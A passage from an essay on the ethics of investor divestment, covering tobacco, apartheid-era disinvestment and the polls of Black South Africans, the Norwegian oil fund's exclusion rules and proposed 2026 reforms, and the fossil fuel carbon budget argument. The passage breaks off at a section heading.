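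Harvard was slow to refuse tobacco money. Its School of Public Health accepted its last tobacco-related donation in 1997, according to The Harvard Crimson, but formally refused such money only in 2002, after the deans of 31 schools of public health had agreed to do so. The claim that investors contribute to the harm fails for most shareholders, but a similar claim is much stronger for universities that accept research money. Blum described how the industry's advertisements and legal testimony used selected findings from research it had funded to suggest that scientists still seriously disagreed about the risks of smoking. He thought that refusing this money might ultimately mean more than divestment. He was probably right, because a university's acceptance of grants was more useful to the companies than its ownership of shares.

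### Buyers and clean hands

An investor can sell a tobacco share only if somebody else buys it. If owning the share is wrong, the seller seems to be paid for passing the wrong on to the buyer, and the company has as many owners as before. This is a decisive objection to selling as a way to reduce the owners' contribution to the harm. The taint argument still holds because it concerns what an investor may take part in, not how many people take part, just as a burglar's partner has a reason to quit even if a replacement is waiting.

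The replacement still pays the partner for the place, which is awkward. The problem is less serious with a tobacco share, because the buyer chooses freely and knows what the company makes. But an investor who never bought the share avoids the problem altogether and has no tobacco profits to give back. The arguments from taint and benefit therefore both support Harvard's ban on future purchases more strongly than its sale of existing shares.

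A harder objection is that refusing to profit from tobacco may be self-indulgent. Joakim Sandberg's *The Ethics of Investing* (2008) argues that avoiding bad companies is too rigid, and too ineffective for individual investors, who control only a tiny part of the market. Sandberg defends more radical alternatives, including making as much money as possible and giving it to good causes. Suppose a hospital's tobacco shares earn $20,000 a year more than any replacement would, and the hospital spends the whole return on helping patients quit smoking. If it sells the shares, the trustees may feel better, but some of those patients will go without help.

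The benefit argument can accommodate this hospital, because it keeps none of the profit. The taint argument is harder to reconcile with it, but complicity may call for responses besides leaving. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, suggests that the Dresden airmen owed regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war, and regards an airman who did not care as morally defective. A hospital that spends its dividends on clinics that help people quit smoking does care, though it would also have a very small financial interest in those clinics failing.

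## The view that the victims' call gives investors their reason: apartheid

Withdrawing from South Africa put at risk the jobs of the Black workers whom campaigners wanted to help. Chief Mangosuthu Buthelezi led KwaZulu, one of the "homelands" the government had set aside for Black South Africans. Africa News Service's *Apartheid Under Siege* (1985) quoted him attacking withdrawal as a luxury that Americans allowed themselves "for the sake of purity of conscience", in "callous disregard for ordinary people". Campaigners replied that Black South Africans had asked for withdrawal.

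They had usually asked for a trade boycott, government sanctions or disinvestment, in which foreign companies would close or sell their South African businesses. A university that divests acts less directly, because it sells its shares in a company in the hope that the company will then leave South Africa.

### The calls

According to Ainslie's *Behind the Boycott*, the African National Congress (ANC), the main Black political movement, launched an economic boycott inside South Africa in April 1959 and hoped from the start for support abroad. That December its president, Albert Lutuli (also spelled Luthuli), and the leaders of the South African Indian Congress and the Liberal Party asked the British public to take part (*Joint Statement by Chief Albert Lutuli, Dr. G.M. Naicker and Peter Brown*, 1959). They said they were looking abroad because petitions and deputations had failed, strikes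 were illegal, and non-white South Africans had little representation in Parliament and too little money for a boycott of their own to hurt much.

They also addressed the objection that a boycott would hit non-white people first. "This may be so," they wrote, but "every organisation which commands any important Non-White support" favoured a boycott. They saw the alternative as endless discrimination.

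British supporters treated the request itself as their reason. In a Spectator letter asking for donations, Altrincham, Ayer and colleagues (1960) wrote, "They have asked for our help: we must now respond." For the next 35 years, the Anti-Apartheid Movement based its boycott campaigns on the South Africans' statement, according to its archive's entry for *Appeal from Chief Luthuli* (1960).

The call soon extended to investors. *Appeal for Action Against Apartheid*, which Lutuli issued with the American civil rights leader Martin Luther King, urged readers, "Don't trade or invest in South Africa" (Lutuli and King, 1962). The two men also wanted the United Nations to call for the country's isolation. In November 1962 the General Assembly asked member states to boycott South African goods and break off diplomatic relations, though it couldn't compel them. The vote showed that many governments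 thought the demand legitimate, but it couldn't show that Black South Africans accepted the resulting hardship, because the white government held their country's seat.

By the 1980s more people were speaking out, and they did not all ask for the same thing. Oliver Tambo, who led the ANC in exile, toured the United States in May 1985 to argue for more pressure, and met executives from most of the largest American investors in South Africa. The Investor Responsibility Research Center (IRRC), a Washington research group, found that Desmond Tutu, the Anglican archbishop, sometimes wanted sanctions aimed at freeing political prisoners and starting negotiations, and at other times wanted a symbolic break in diplomatic relations. *What will Kennedy say now?*, a 1988 article in a magazine sympathetic to Buthelezi, summarized the IRRC's findings.

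The trade unions had the most to lose from disinvestment. *Sanctions and Disinvestment* (Reed, 1986), an article in a Marxist journal, quotes two of their statements. In June 1984 the union federation FOSATU said it was concerned about its members' jobs but believed the pressure for disinvestment "has had a positive effect". In late 1985 a larger federation, COSATU, resolved at its founding congress that international pressure, including disinvestment or the threat of it, was "essential and effective". It wanted the pressure to increase if the government refused to change.

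### What a request changes

Suppose an American carmaker employs 1,000 Black workers in Port Elizabeth, and a church pension fund in Ohio wants the company to leave South Africa. The fund risks a little of its return, while the workers risk their wages. If nobody there has asked for this, the fund is open to a charge of paternalism, because it is deciding for the workers how much they should sacrifice for their freedom. A request from their own union largely answers that charge, because the fund is then following the workers' judgment.

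The request is also evidence about the hardship involved, because workers know better than a trustee in Ohio what the jobs are worth to their families and what life under apartheid is like. But they have no such advantage in predicting how the cabinet will react to a fall in foreign investment, so a union that judges the hardship correctly can still be wrong about what divestment will achieve.

Consent is more difficult. A worker who knowingly accepts the risk of losing her job has much less reason to complain if she loses it. But she can't consent for the others, and some of the 1,000 will want the plant to stay. Requiring all of them to agree would go too far, because it would rule out nearly every strike. It would also ignore the workers who want the company to leave, who have not consented to living under apartheid. It seems more reasonable to require broad support among the people who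 would bear the loss, and a loss in proportion to what it might achieve.

Finally, outsiders can use a request to decide what to do. The fund could have pressed the carmaker to treat its workers better under the Sullivan Principles, a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa, or paid for scholarships. A call for withdrawal gives supporters in many countries a common demand that the people concerned have chosen.

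Campaigners sometimes put the victims' request ahead of the economics. Mauritius Times' *Boycott S.A. Products* answered the objection about unemployment by pointing out that farms would need some workers whether or not they sold their produce. But it gave more weight to the fact that Africans themselves had asked for the boycott.

This matters only if withdrawal hurts somebody. If the Ohio fund sells its shares and the plant carries on as before, the fund doesn't need the workers' permission, and Buthelezi's accusation fails too. But campaigners who claim that divestment puts heavy pressure on South Africa cannot also treat the harm to workers as negligible.

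### What Black South Africans told the pollsters

By 1985 both sides in the American debate were appealing to Black opinion. In March the Embassy of South Africa (1985), whose government did not let most of its people vote, sent George Crockett, a congressman from Michigan, statements in which Black leaders, trade unionists and opposition parties opposed disinvestment. Eighteen months later Walter Allen, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, recommended that Crockett read a book by Mark Orkin, a South African researcher whose survey suggested that Black opinion favored disinvestment.

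The best-known survey supporting the embassy's side was by Lawrence Schlemmer, a sociologist at the University of Natal. His team interviewed Black production workers in 1984. One question, reproduced in Schlemmer's *Black workers attitudes*, described two men, Samuel and Joseph. Samuel wants people overseas to stop buying South African goods and paying for factories, "so as to frighten the South African government into getting rid of Apartheid". Joseph wants them to continue "because it makes jobs for all people in South Africa". Three quarters of the workers agreed with Joseph.

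Orkin's 1985 survey covered only the cities and gave people three positions to choose from. Reed reported that 73% favoured some form of disinvestment. Two years later, Orkin's group, the Community Agency for Social Enquiry, ran a second survey on sanctions that included the countryside and added a question about jobs. Mail & Guardian's *Blacks do back sanctions, warns survey* (1987) gave the results of both surveys.

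| Survey | Respondents | Positions offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlemmer, 1984: Samuel or Joseph | 451 Black production workers in the Transvaal and Port Elizabeth | Withdraw to frighten the government; keep investing to make jobs | 25%; 75% |
| Schlemmer, 1984: American factories | The same workers | None, because they strengthen the government; only with high wages, good pensions and housing help, even if that means fewer jobs; as many as possible | 9%; 32%; 59% |
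| Orkin, 1985 | Black city residents | Hard-line disinvestment; conditional disinvestment; no disinvestment | About a quarter; a half; a quarter |
| Orkin, 1987: sanctions | 800 Black people, 59% of them rural | Until the government surrenders power; until it frees prisoners, abandons apartheid and meets other conditions; no sanctions | 21%; 46%; 26% |
| Orkin, 1987: sanctions that cost Black jobs | The same people | Support whatever the losses; support if some but not many lose their jobs; no support if any do | 14%; 26%; 60% |

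The two surveys' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. About a quarter of Schlemmer's workers sided with Samuel, and about a quarter of Orkin's respondents in 1985 favoured disinvestment without conditions. Orkin reached 73% by adding people who favoured it on conditions. Schlemmer also offered a conditional position, which 32% chose, but its conditions concerned pay and housing, and he counted these workers as wanting the companies to stay. Somebody who wanted foreign companies in South Africa only on strict terms could easily have been counted as an opponent of disinvestment in Schlemmer's survey and a supporter in Orkin's.

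The wording also pushed respondents both ways. Schlemmer thought his question favoured Samuel, since it mentioned getting rid of apartheid, and he found it remarkable that so few agreed with Samuel. But Joseph says that investment makes jobs, whereas Samuel only hopes to frighten the government, so respondents had to choose between a definite gain and an uncertain one.

Orkin's 1987 question named supporters of each position. It told people that opponents of sanctions included the president, P. W. Botha, his government, the white opposition Progressive Federal Party, the businessman Harry Oppenheimer and homeland leaders like Buthelezi. Schlemmer objected that this forced respondents to choose between their view of sanctions and their political loyalties, and was surprised that as many as 26% still opposed sanctions. Orkin answered that people needed to know where the parties stood. Schlemmer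 was right that naming them biased the answers. Orkin's reason would be a good one for a ballot paper, but it is weaker for a survey meant to find out whether people think sanctions are worth the cost.

Wording probably does not explain the whole difference. Schlemmer interviewed only factory workers, before the uprising that spread through the townships from late 1984. Respondents may also have been afraid. Malcolm Rifkind, a British minister, cited Schlemmer's 75% in Parliament in April 1985 but warned that such polls needed "some caution" in South African conditions (Hansard, 1985). The IRRC later discounted the concern about fear because the state seemed more interested in silencing public figures than ordinary people.

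The most informative result concerns jobs. In 1987 two thirds of Orkin's respondents supported sanctions, but only 40% would accept any Black job losses, and only 14% would accept them without limit. *Black Jobs Equal Black Progress*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece against sanctions, quoted the IRRC's conclusion from six polls that support never exceeded 26% once people weighed the possible unemployment. That figure understates the support in Orkin's survey because it leaves out people who would tolerate a few losses. Even so, most Black South Africans polled had not agreed to give up jobs for sanctions.

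They may still have wanted sanctions that would work quickly. Orkin said that unions and churches were calling for comprehensive, mandatory measures so that hardship would last "for the shortest possible time". According to the IRRC, many COSATU members wanted one decisive blow that would disable the government. Instead, companies and foreign governments acted piecemeal, which hurt the members without visibly affecting the white establishment, and by 1988 COSATU seemed to be shifting its position on disinvestment. A divestment campaign can hardly deliver a single blow, because it wins over one university or pension fund at a time.

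### Who could speak for people without a vote

The government had banned the ANC, so the ANC could not test its support in a national election. In Orkin's 1987 survey, 24% of respondents supported the ANC, 11% Inkatha (Buthelezi's party), 7% the United Democratic Front (an anti-apartheid coalition), 6% Tutu and 10% the government. In 1959 Lutuli could claim that every important organisation agreed about the boycott, but nobody could claim that in the 1980s. Buthelezi held office in a system that the white government had designed, which is a reason to be wary of his claim to speak for others, but he also had a real following.

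Helen Suzman, a white member of parliament for the Progressive Federal Party, had fought apartheid laws for decades, and she opposed divestment too. Her record makes it hard to dismiss her judgment that withdrawal would do more harm than good. But Black South Africans had not elected her and she did not risk losing a factory job, so she could not give or refuse consent on the workers' behalf.

COSATU had the best claim to speak for the people divestment would hurt. *COSATU Launch* reports that 870 delegates attended its founding congress, representing 33 unions with 449,679 paid-up members. Those members could lose their jobs if foreign companies left, and they had a say in what their unions decided. Still, the leaders may have supported divestment more strongly than the members did. Schlemmer found in 1984 that union members were no more likely than other workers to side with Samuel, and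 only 13% of them wanted American companies to leave altogether. COSATU also did not represent the unemployed, whose number Reed put at three million or more.

Schlemmer argued that campaigners abroad should heed the preferences of the workers they were campaigning for. He thought only middle-class activists, who did not have to worry about survival, could blame workers for putting it first. That is a fair criticism of anyone who ignores the surveys. But a poll records what people tell an interviewer, usually about a choice someone else has framed. A union can debate the choice, change its terms and try to win something in return for its members' losses. It makes sense to trust the polls more on how much hardship people will accept, and the organisations more on how to use the pressure.

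On that basis, foreign campaigners could cite the call to rebut the charge that they were ignoring Black South Africans, but not to justify causing unlimited unemployment. A campaigner who told a trustee in 1986 that "Black South Africans want this" left out a great deal.

### Whether investors need a call

Even a unanimous call would not have been sufficient. Businesses warned that sanctions would also cause hardship in neighbouring countries, and South Africans could not consent to that on their neighbours' behalf. A call also cannot establish that a particular company helps sustain the injustice, or that the injustice is as grave as the people making the call believe.

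The campaign for divestment from Israel depends on the last point. In July 2005 more than 170 Palestinian organisations called for boycotts, divestment and sanctions, modelled on the campaign against apartheid. Supporters argue that Palestinians in the occupied territories, like Black South Africans, live under a government they cannot vote out and are asking for peaceful pressure from abroad. Opponents reply that Israel's Arab citizens vote and sit in parliament, and that the conflict is between two national movements with claims to the same land. They also point out that Palestinian leaders disagree about the call. Mahmoud Abbas, the president of the Palestinian Authority, said in 2013 that he supported a boycott of products from Israeli settlements but not of Israel itself. The call makes it harder to dismiss foreign supporters as meddlers, but it doesn't settle whether the comparison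 with apartheid is right.

A call isn't necessary either. Suppose the South African police had frightened everyone into silence, and an American company was selling the police computers they used to enforce apartheid. A shareholder would still have had good reason to object. Without a call, she would have been less sure whether to press the company to stop those sales or to leave the country altogether, since its Black employees would lose their jobs if it left.

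## The view that some products and some risks are unacceptable: arms and the Norwegian oil fund

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so investors who refuse to own companies that help build warheads are objecting to what the warheads would do if a government fired them. Unlike opponents of apartheid, who could ask the people suffering under it what they wanted, these investors cannot consult the victims of a future nuclear war.

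### Weapons that fail in normal use

Investors who exclude arms makers usually ask whether a weapon, in normal use, violates humanitarian principles. The laws of war forbid attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians, and weapons that cause needless suffering. An anti-personnel mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, including a farmer ten years after the war. A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, and some lie unexploded until somebody picks them up. A nuclear weapon fired at a city kills enormous numbers of civilians. A rifle passes the test because a soldier can aim it at another soldier, even though rifles have killed far more people than nuclear weapons have.

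This test concerns the harm that would follow if somebody used the product as intended. An investor who applies it only has to know what a company makes, not how likely anyone is to use it. The drawback is that she treats a missile that will probably sit in its silo for forty years the same as a mine that will be in the ground next month. There is good reason to accept this for nuclear weapons, because the company finishes its part long before anyone decides to fire, and an investor who waited for clearer signs of danger would probably see them too late.

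Treaties support some of these exclusions. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 forbid their members to make or use the weapons, or to assist anyone who does. Governments disagree about whether owning a manufacturer's shares counts as assistance. Norway decided in 2002 that owning shares could count. Its state oil fund dropped Singapore Technologies Engineering, which made anti-personnel mines, after legal advisers concluded that even a modest investment might break the Mine Ban Treaty. This is a broad reading of "assist" when an investor only buys existing shares.

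The law on nuclear weapons is weaker. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and commits its members to negotiate toward disarmament. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, and neither has Norway. A Norwegian investor who excludes companies that make them therefore goes further than the law requires.

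The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, and the Dutch peace organization PAX have tried to make such exclusions normal. Their project Don't Bank on the Bomb lists the companies that build nuclear weapons and the banks, insurers and pension funds that lend to them, help them sell bonds or hold their shares. Campaigners can then confront each institution with the figures on its own financing of these companies.

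Drawing up the lists also requires deciding which companies count. In a submission to a Norwegian government committee, ICAN (2026) included technology with both military and civilian uses, but left out technology that could be adapted for nuclear war but wasn't designed for it. This definition covers a maker of guidance systems for nuclear missiles but not a maker of ordinary computer chips.

### The Norwegian fund's two tests

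Norway invests its oil revenue abroad through a state-owned fund, the Government Pension Fund Global. Euronews' *Norway may open €2 trillion wealth fund to nuclear weapons makers* (2026) describes it as the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. It holds stakes in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to the Norwegian School of Economics article *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026).

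The fund's ethical rules go back to a 2003 report by a committee led by Hans Petter Graver, a law professor. The report gave the fund two obligations, to earn a good return for future generations and to avoid complicity in grossly unethical acts. The committee thought that owning shares in a company likely to commit such acts could amount to complicity, because the investor means to profit from the company, has a lasting connection with it, and was free not to invest. None of these reasons depends on the investor giving the company money. The last reason seems weaker for a fund that buys a little of nearly everything, but such a fund can still leave a company out.

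In November 2004 the government adopted guidelines based on the report and set up a Council on Ethics, with five members and its own staff. The council investigated companies and recommended which to exclude and which to place under observation, meaning on a public watch list. The finance ministry made the final decisions until 2015, when Norges Bank, the central bank and the fund's manager, took over.

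The council has applied two kinds of test, and both remain in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026). The product test covers companies that develop or produce weapons, or key components for them, that violate fundamental humanitarian principles in normal use. The guidelines list biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, non-detectable fragments, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The test also covers tobacco, recreational cannabis and, above certain thresholds, thermal coal. The weapons rule has no threshold, so the fund has excluded Boeing and Airbus, although both are better known for passenger planes.

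The conduct test covers a company's actions, regardless of its products. A company fails if the council sees an "unacceptable risk" that it will commit, or help others commit, grave wrongs such as human rights violations, abuses in war, severe environmental damage or gross corruption. One ground is selling weapons to states that use them in serious and systematic violations of the laws of war. A catch-all ground covers any other particularly serious violation of fundamental ethical norms.

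### Why past wrongs are not enough

The conduct test concerns the risk of future wrongs. In 2005 the council made a recommendation on the French oil company Total, which had helped build a gas pipeline in Burma in the 1990s while the Burmese army guarding the project used forced labor. The council thought Total had probably known about abuses during construction and failed to prevent them, but it treated that record only as evidence of what the company might do next. It advised the fund to keep its shares because the pipeline was finished and it did not find enough risk of new violations.

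The council reached the opposite conclusion about Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machines, in a recommendation published in August 2025. It found that Israeli forces were using Caterpillar's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully and on a large scale, and that Caterpillar had done nothing to prevent this. Because deliveries of the machines to Israel were about to resume, the council saw an unacceptable risk that Caterpillar would contribute to further violations. Norges Bank agreed, and on August 25 the fund announced that it was divesting from Caterpillar and five Israeli companies (Wergeland and Lydersen 2026, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*).

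Caterpillar would have passed the product test easily, because people normally use bulldozers to clear land and dig foundations. The five Israeli companies were banks that the council linked to construction in West Bank settlements. Yale's definition of social injury does not cover doing business with other companies that cause harm, so the banks probably would not have met it.

Exclusion is not a punishment, so the council doesn't have to prove guilt as a court would, and a company can return to the fund once its wrongdoing stops. But a company whose wrongdoing ends before the council reviews it may never be excluded. That outcome is consistent with the taint argument, since an owner of Total in 2005 was no longer taking part in forced labor. It is a problem for the benefit argument, because the fund kept earning money from a pipeline built under those conditions.

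The guidelines do not set a probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable. A single threshold would make little sense, because it would be reasonable to tolerate a much smaller chance of massacre than of bribery. But without one, a company can't tell exactly where the limit lies, and neither can a minister who fears the council will find that one of the fund's largest holdings exceeds it.

### Autonomous weapons and surveillance technology

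The guidelines do not mention autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. An earlier government commission wanted the fund to stop investing in makers of lethal ones, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway wealth fund must have wider human rights view when blacklisting firms*. The word "including" before the guidelines' list of weapons gives the council some room to argue that an unlisted weapon also fails the test. Whether an autonomous weapon fails would have to depend on the system. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles does not threaten civilians in normal use, while a drone that hunts for people in a town may be unable to tell a fighter from a civilian.

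The guidelines also don't name surveillance technology, but a company that sells it can be excluded under the conduct test. In 2022 Norges Bank excluded Cognyte, an Israeli company, because of the risk that its surveillance products contributed to serious human rights violations by the states that bought them. The council would presumably have to treat a general-purpose AI model the same way. Such a model's normal uses include writing code and answering questions, so an objection would have to concern how the developer behaves or whom it supplies.

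### The suspension of 2025

The US State Department said that it was "very troubled" by the decision on Caterpillar, and more than half of the fund's investments are in the United States, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*. The reasoning for excluding a supplier of bulldozers might also apply to suppliers of computing power, and a United Nations expert had accused big technology companies of helping Israel by selling it cloud computing. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the fund might have to sell its holdings in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which were worth roughly $100 billion.

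Alphabet builds frontier AI itself, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars in the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Any attempt to exclude the industry's main backers would therefore face the same difficulty.

In November 2025 parliament suspended the council's power to recommend exclusions. The Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Christian Democrats and the Centre Party backed the Labour government's proposal after a very quick process, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer*, from the campaign group ICAN Norge, complains that parliament skipped the usual committee stage. Cecilie Hellestveit, a member of the council, resigned.

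Under the interim guidelines, which took effect on November 7, the council still investigates companies, but it may only identify them to Norges Bank as candidates for engagement. It may recommend lifting an existing exclusion, and the bank may do so, but neither may add a new one. The ministry asked for extra care where conditions might change quickly, such as in an armed conflict, according to the Norwegian government's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*.

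The government also appointed a committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, to propose permanent rules. According to the committee's mandate, it would be harder for the fund to remain a global index fund if it could not own the world's largest companies. That is true, and excluding them could cost the fund a considerable amount. But if the rules exclude a small company and spare a very large one for the same conduct, exclusion no longer depends only on how bad the conduct is.

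### Readmitting the makers of nuclear weapons

Gjedrem's committee delivered its report, NOU 2026:11, on October 15, 2026. It kept the two obligations from 2003 but changed who does what.

| | Until November 2025 | Interim guidelines | Committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Ethics | Recommended exclusion or observation | Identifies companies for engagement; may recommend lifting exclusions | Assesses the risk of serious wrongs, without recommending a measure |
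| Norges Bank | Made the final decision | Engages; may lift exclusions but not add any | Chooses the measure, normally trying engagement first |
| Makers of nuclear weapons | Excluded | Existing exclusions stand unless the bank lifts them | Excluded, unless based in an allied state that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as a nuclear-weapon state |

In practice the exception would let in American, British and French companies. The committee, quoted in Teknisk Ukeblad, argues that the security situation has changed, that protection by NATO's nuclear weapons has become more important, and that these companies make weapons Norway needs for its own defense. Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, calls the present rule a paradox because Norway relies on a nuclear deterrent but bars its fund from owning the companies that make it. Knut Kjaer, the fund's first chief executive, similarly told Reuters,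 in a story carried by bbc.bm, that Norway buys arms from companies it forbids the fund to hold.

Norway's need for the weapons is a poor reason for its oil fund to own shares in the companies that make them. If the fund bought back existing Boeing shares from other investors, that would do nothing to strengthen NATO. A country may also prefer not to earn dividends from something terrible, even if it depends on it.

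Gjedrem gave a better reason when he presented the report. He said the committee believed "it is ethical to produce nuclear weapons" within the Non-Proliferation Treaty (quoted in ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*). If he is right, shareholders are not complicit in any wrong, and the taint argument fails. His claim depends on what the normal use of a nuclear weapon is. For supporters of deterrence, it is to deter an attack without being fired, but this works only because somebody is prepared to fire it. Beatrice Fihn, who accepted the Nobel Prize on ICAN's behalf, told Kirkedam and Dingsøyr (2026), in *Fredsprisvinner refser nye anbefalinger for oljefondet*, that Norwegians' money would finance a threat to commit mass murder of civilians.

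A threat can prevent a war, so Fihn's description doesn't prove that deterrence is wrong. The treaty doesn't settle the question, because it also recognizes Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states, and the committee would still exclude their companies. The exception depends on the alliance. It would allow a warhead component from France but not from China, although the two warheads would do the same damage to a city. Trusting France more is reasonable, but it requires judging who might fire the weapon and why, which the product test was meant to avoid.

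The same reasoning could extend to other weapons. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, have left the Mine Ban Treaty so that they can defend themselves with mines. Norway remains a member, so it has a legal reason to keep excluding mine makers while readmitting warhead makers, although the humanitarian reason for excluding both was the same.

The exception is also hard to reconcile with the committee's wish to keep the fund out of politics. Gjedrem insisted that the fund is not for exerting influence. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) had already warned that foreigners might see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy. A list that sorts nuclear companies by whether their governments are Norway's allies would give them more reason to think so.

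The Norwegian Red Cross objects mainly that investing would signal to the world that nuclear weapons are acceptable, a signal it calls life-threatening. ICAN made the same point before the committee reported. Their concern is stronger now than it would have been in 2004, because lifting a twenty-year ban attracts more attention than never imposing one. Fawzi Warsame, who leads Labour's youth organization, objected to earning money "at the risk of wiping out humanity", according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

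### Who would decide

The new division of labor may matter more than the nuclear exception, because it would apply to every company. Amnesty International France's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* criticizes the committee for weakening the council and for letting some of its assessments stay confidential. Amnesty also fears that some companies would become too important to exclude, even after engagement had failed. But NHH reports that the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them should remain public. If both accounts are accurate, outsiders would learn why the bank excluded a company, but not always why it kept one.

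The proposal would remove the public recommendation that Norges Bank had to accept or openly reject. It would not give the bank a new power to refuse, because the bank already made the final decision before 2025. Losing the recommendation is a real loss, because the bank also has to earn high returns, which its governor, Ida Wolden Bache, describes as the fund's purpose. Still, the bank knows more than the council about whether a company is likely to respond to its owners, and trying engagement first does not ignore harm if the bank sells when engagement fails. LO (2026), Norway's largest trade union confederation, reports that Stoltenberg has promised to base the new rules on United Nations and OECD standards for responsible business. Under those standards too, investors should use their influence before selling.

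The government has not committed to the proposals. Stoltenberg declined to take a position on any of them when he received the report, and the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the government would make its own proposal after a public consultation. The Progress Party supports readmitting the nuclear companies, while the Greens and the Socialist Left, on whom Labour relies to pass its budget, oppose it. Parliament is due to vote in June 2027, and the interim guidelines apply until new rules replace them.

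## The view that a business built on future harm should not be financed: fossil fuels

People buy coal, oil and gas to burn them, and burning them releases carbon dioxide. An investor who objects to fossil fuels therefore doesn't have to guess whether anyone will use the product, unlike one who objects to nuclear missiles, which may never be fired. Most of the harm is still to come, but scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of fuel will cause. Campaigners have used these estimates to argue that the industry's plans can succeed only if governments fail to limit climate change.

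### Three numbers

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that warming depends mainly on the total amount people have emitted, and much less on when. A limit on warming therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit without exceeding the limit. In *Unburnable Carbon* (2011), Carbon Tracker, a London group of financial analysts and environmentalists, compared the budget for 2°C of warming with the world's fossil fuel reserves. Bill McKibben's Rolling Stone article *Global Warming’s Terrifying New Math* (2012) used the comparison to argue for divestment.

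McKibben, an American writer and co-founder of the climate group 350.org, started from the 2°C limit that governments had endorsed in Copenhagen in 2009. For a four-in-five chance of staying below it, people could emit about 565 more gigatons (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide by the middle of the century. Burning the coal, oil and gas reserves of companies and fuel-producing countries would release 2,795 gigatons, about five times that amount, so about 80% of the reserves had to stay in the ground.

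The companies planned to sell their reserves, borrowed money against them, and were paying to find more. ExxonMobil intended to spend $37 billion a year on exploration through 2016, and CCCEP's *$674 billion annual spend on ‘unburnable’ fossil fuel assets* gives an estimate for the whole industry. McKibben concluded that the industry could carry out its plans only if the world broke the limit. The writer Naomi Klein told him that campaigners can press most companies to give up their worst practices, but that for this industry "wrecking the planet is their business model".

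To conclude from this that investors should divest, a campaigner also needs the moral premise that it is wrong to own or finance a business that can succeed only if a disaster happens. The premise can apply even if nobody wants the disaster. Oil executives would presumably be glad to learn that carbon dioxide was harmless, but they intend to sell the oil either way.

The argument has a gap because the sum covers the whole industry. ExxonMobil's reserves held about 40 gigatons, or 7% of the budget, so it could have sold every barrel without breaking the limit if its rivals had left enough of theirs in the ground. A company whose oil is very cheap to extract can consistently plan to be one of the last sellers. But not every company can be one, and the plan is hard to believe from a company that is also looking for expensive oil in the Arctic. To show that a particular company's business is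 incompatible with the limit, a campaigner has to examine its plans as well as the industry total.

Companies could also burn more within the budget if they captured the carbon or removed it from the air, but so far this is mostly a hope. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) reports that new removal methods, which exclude planting trees, offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions.

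### The same sum in 2026

In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project put the remaining carbon dioxide budget for 1.5°C, the stricter goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement, at 150 gigatons. Its estimate for 2°C was 1,055 gigatons at the start of 2026. The world will emit about 43.3 gigatons this year. Burning the reserves listed in the first public inventory, described in Trends MENA's *Fossil fuel reserves contain 3.5tn tonnes of CO2*, would release 3,500 gigatons, though that figure includes other greenhouse gases.

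| | 2012, for 2°C | 2026, for 2°C | 2026, for 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon budget (gigatons) | 565 | 1,055 | 150 |
| Emissions from burning all reserves (gigatons) | 2,795 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Reserves as a multiple of the budget | 5 | 3.3 | 23 |
| Share that must stay in the ground | 80% | 70% | 96% |
| Time until the budget runs out | 16 years | 25 years | Under 4 years |

The budget for 2°C has almost doubled, although the world has been using it up for fourteen years. This is partly because scientists now usually quote budgets for a 50% chance of staying below the limit, whereas McKibben wanted an 80% chance. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 gigatons for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, but only 30 for an 83% chance. Scientists also revise their estimates. The 130-gigaton figure did not change after a year in which the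 world emitted 42 gigatons, because human-caused warming had risen less than they expected.

These uncertainties matter a great deal to a government planning the next ten years but much less to McKibben's argument, because the 2°C budget would have to be more than three times the current estimate before the world could burn all its reserves.

The case against looking for more fuel has become stronger, at least if warming is to be limited to 1.5°C. A study reported by PE Media Network found that almost 40% of the reserves in fields and mines already producing or under construction would have to stay in the ground to meet that limit. Oil Change International, a campaign group, raised the share to almost 60% using data for 2023. On either estimate, a company that opens a new field adds to reserves that already exceed what can be extracted within the limit.

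But the world is about to exceed that limit. In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme called exceeding 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable" and expected 2.8°C by the end of the century under current policies, according to Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026). It would be strange to single out oil companies for breaking a limit when nearly every government is breaking it too. But the harm keeps growing after 1.5°C, so campaigners can make the same argument about 2°C, though with a smaller surplus.

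### Consensus and a limit

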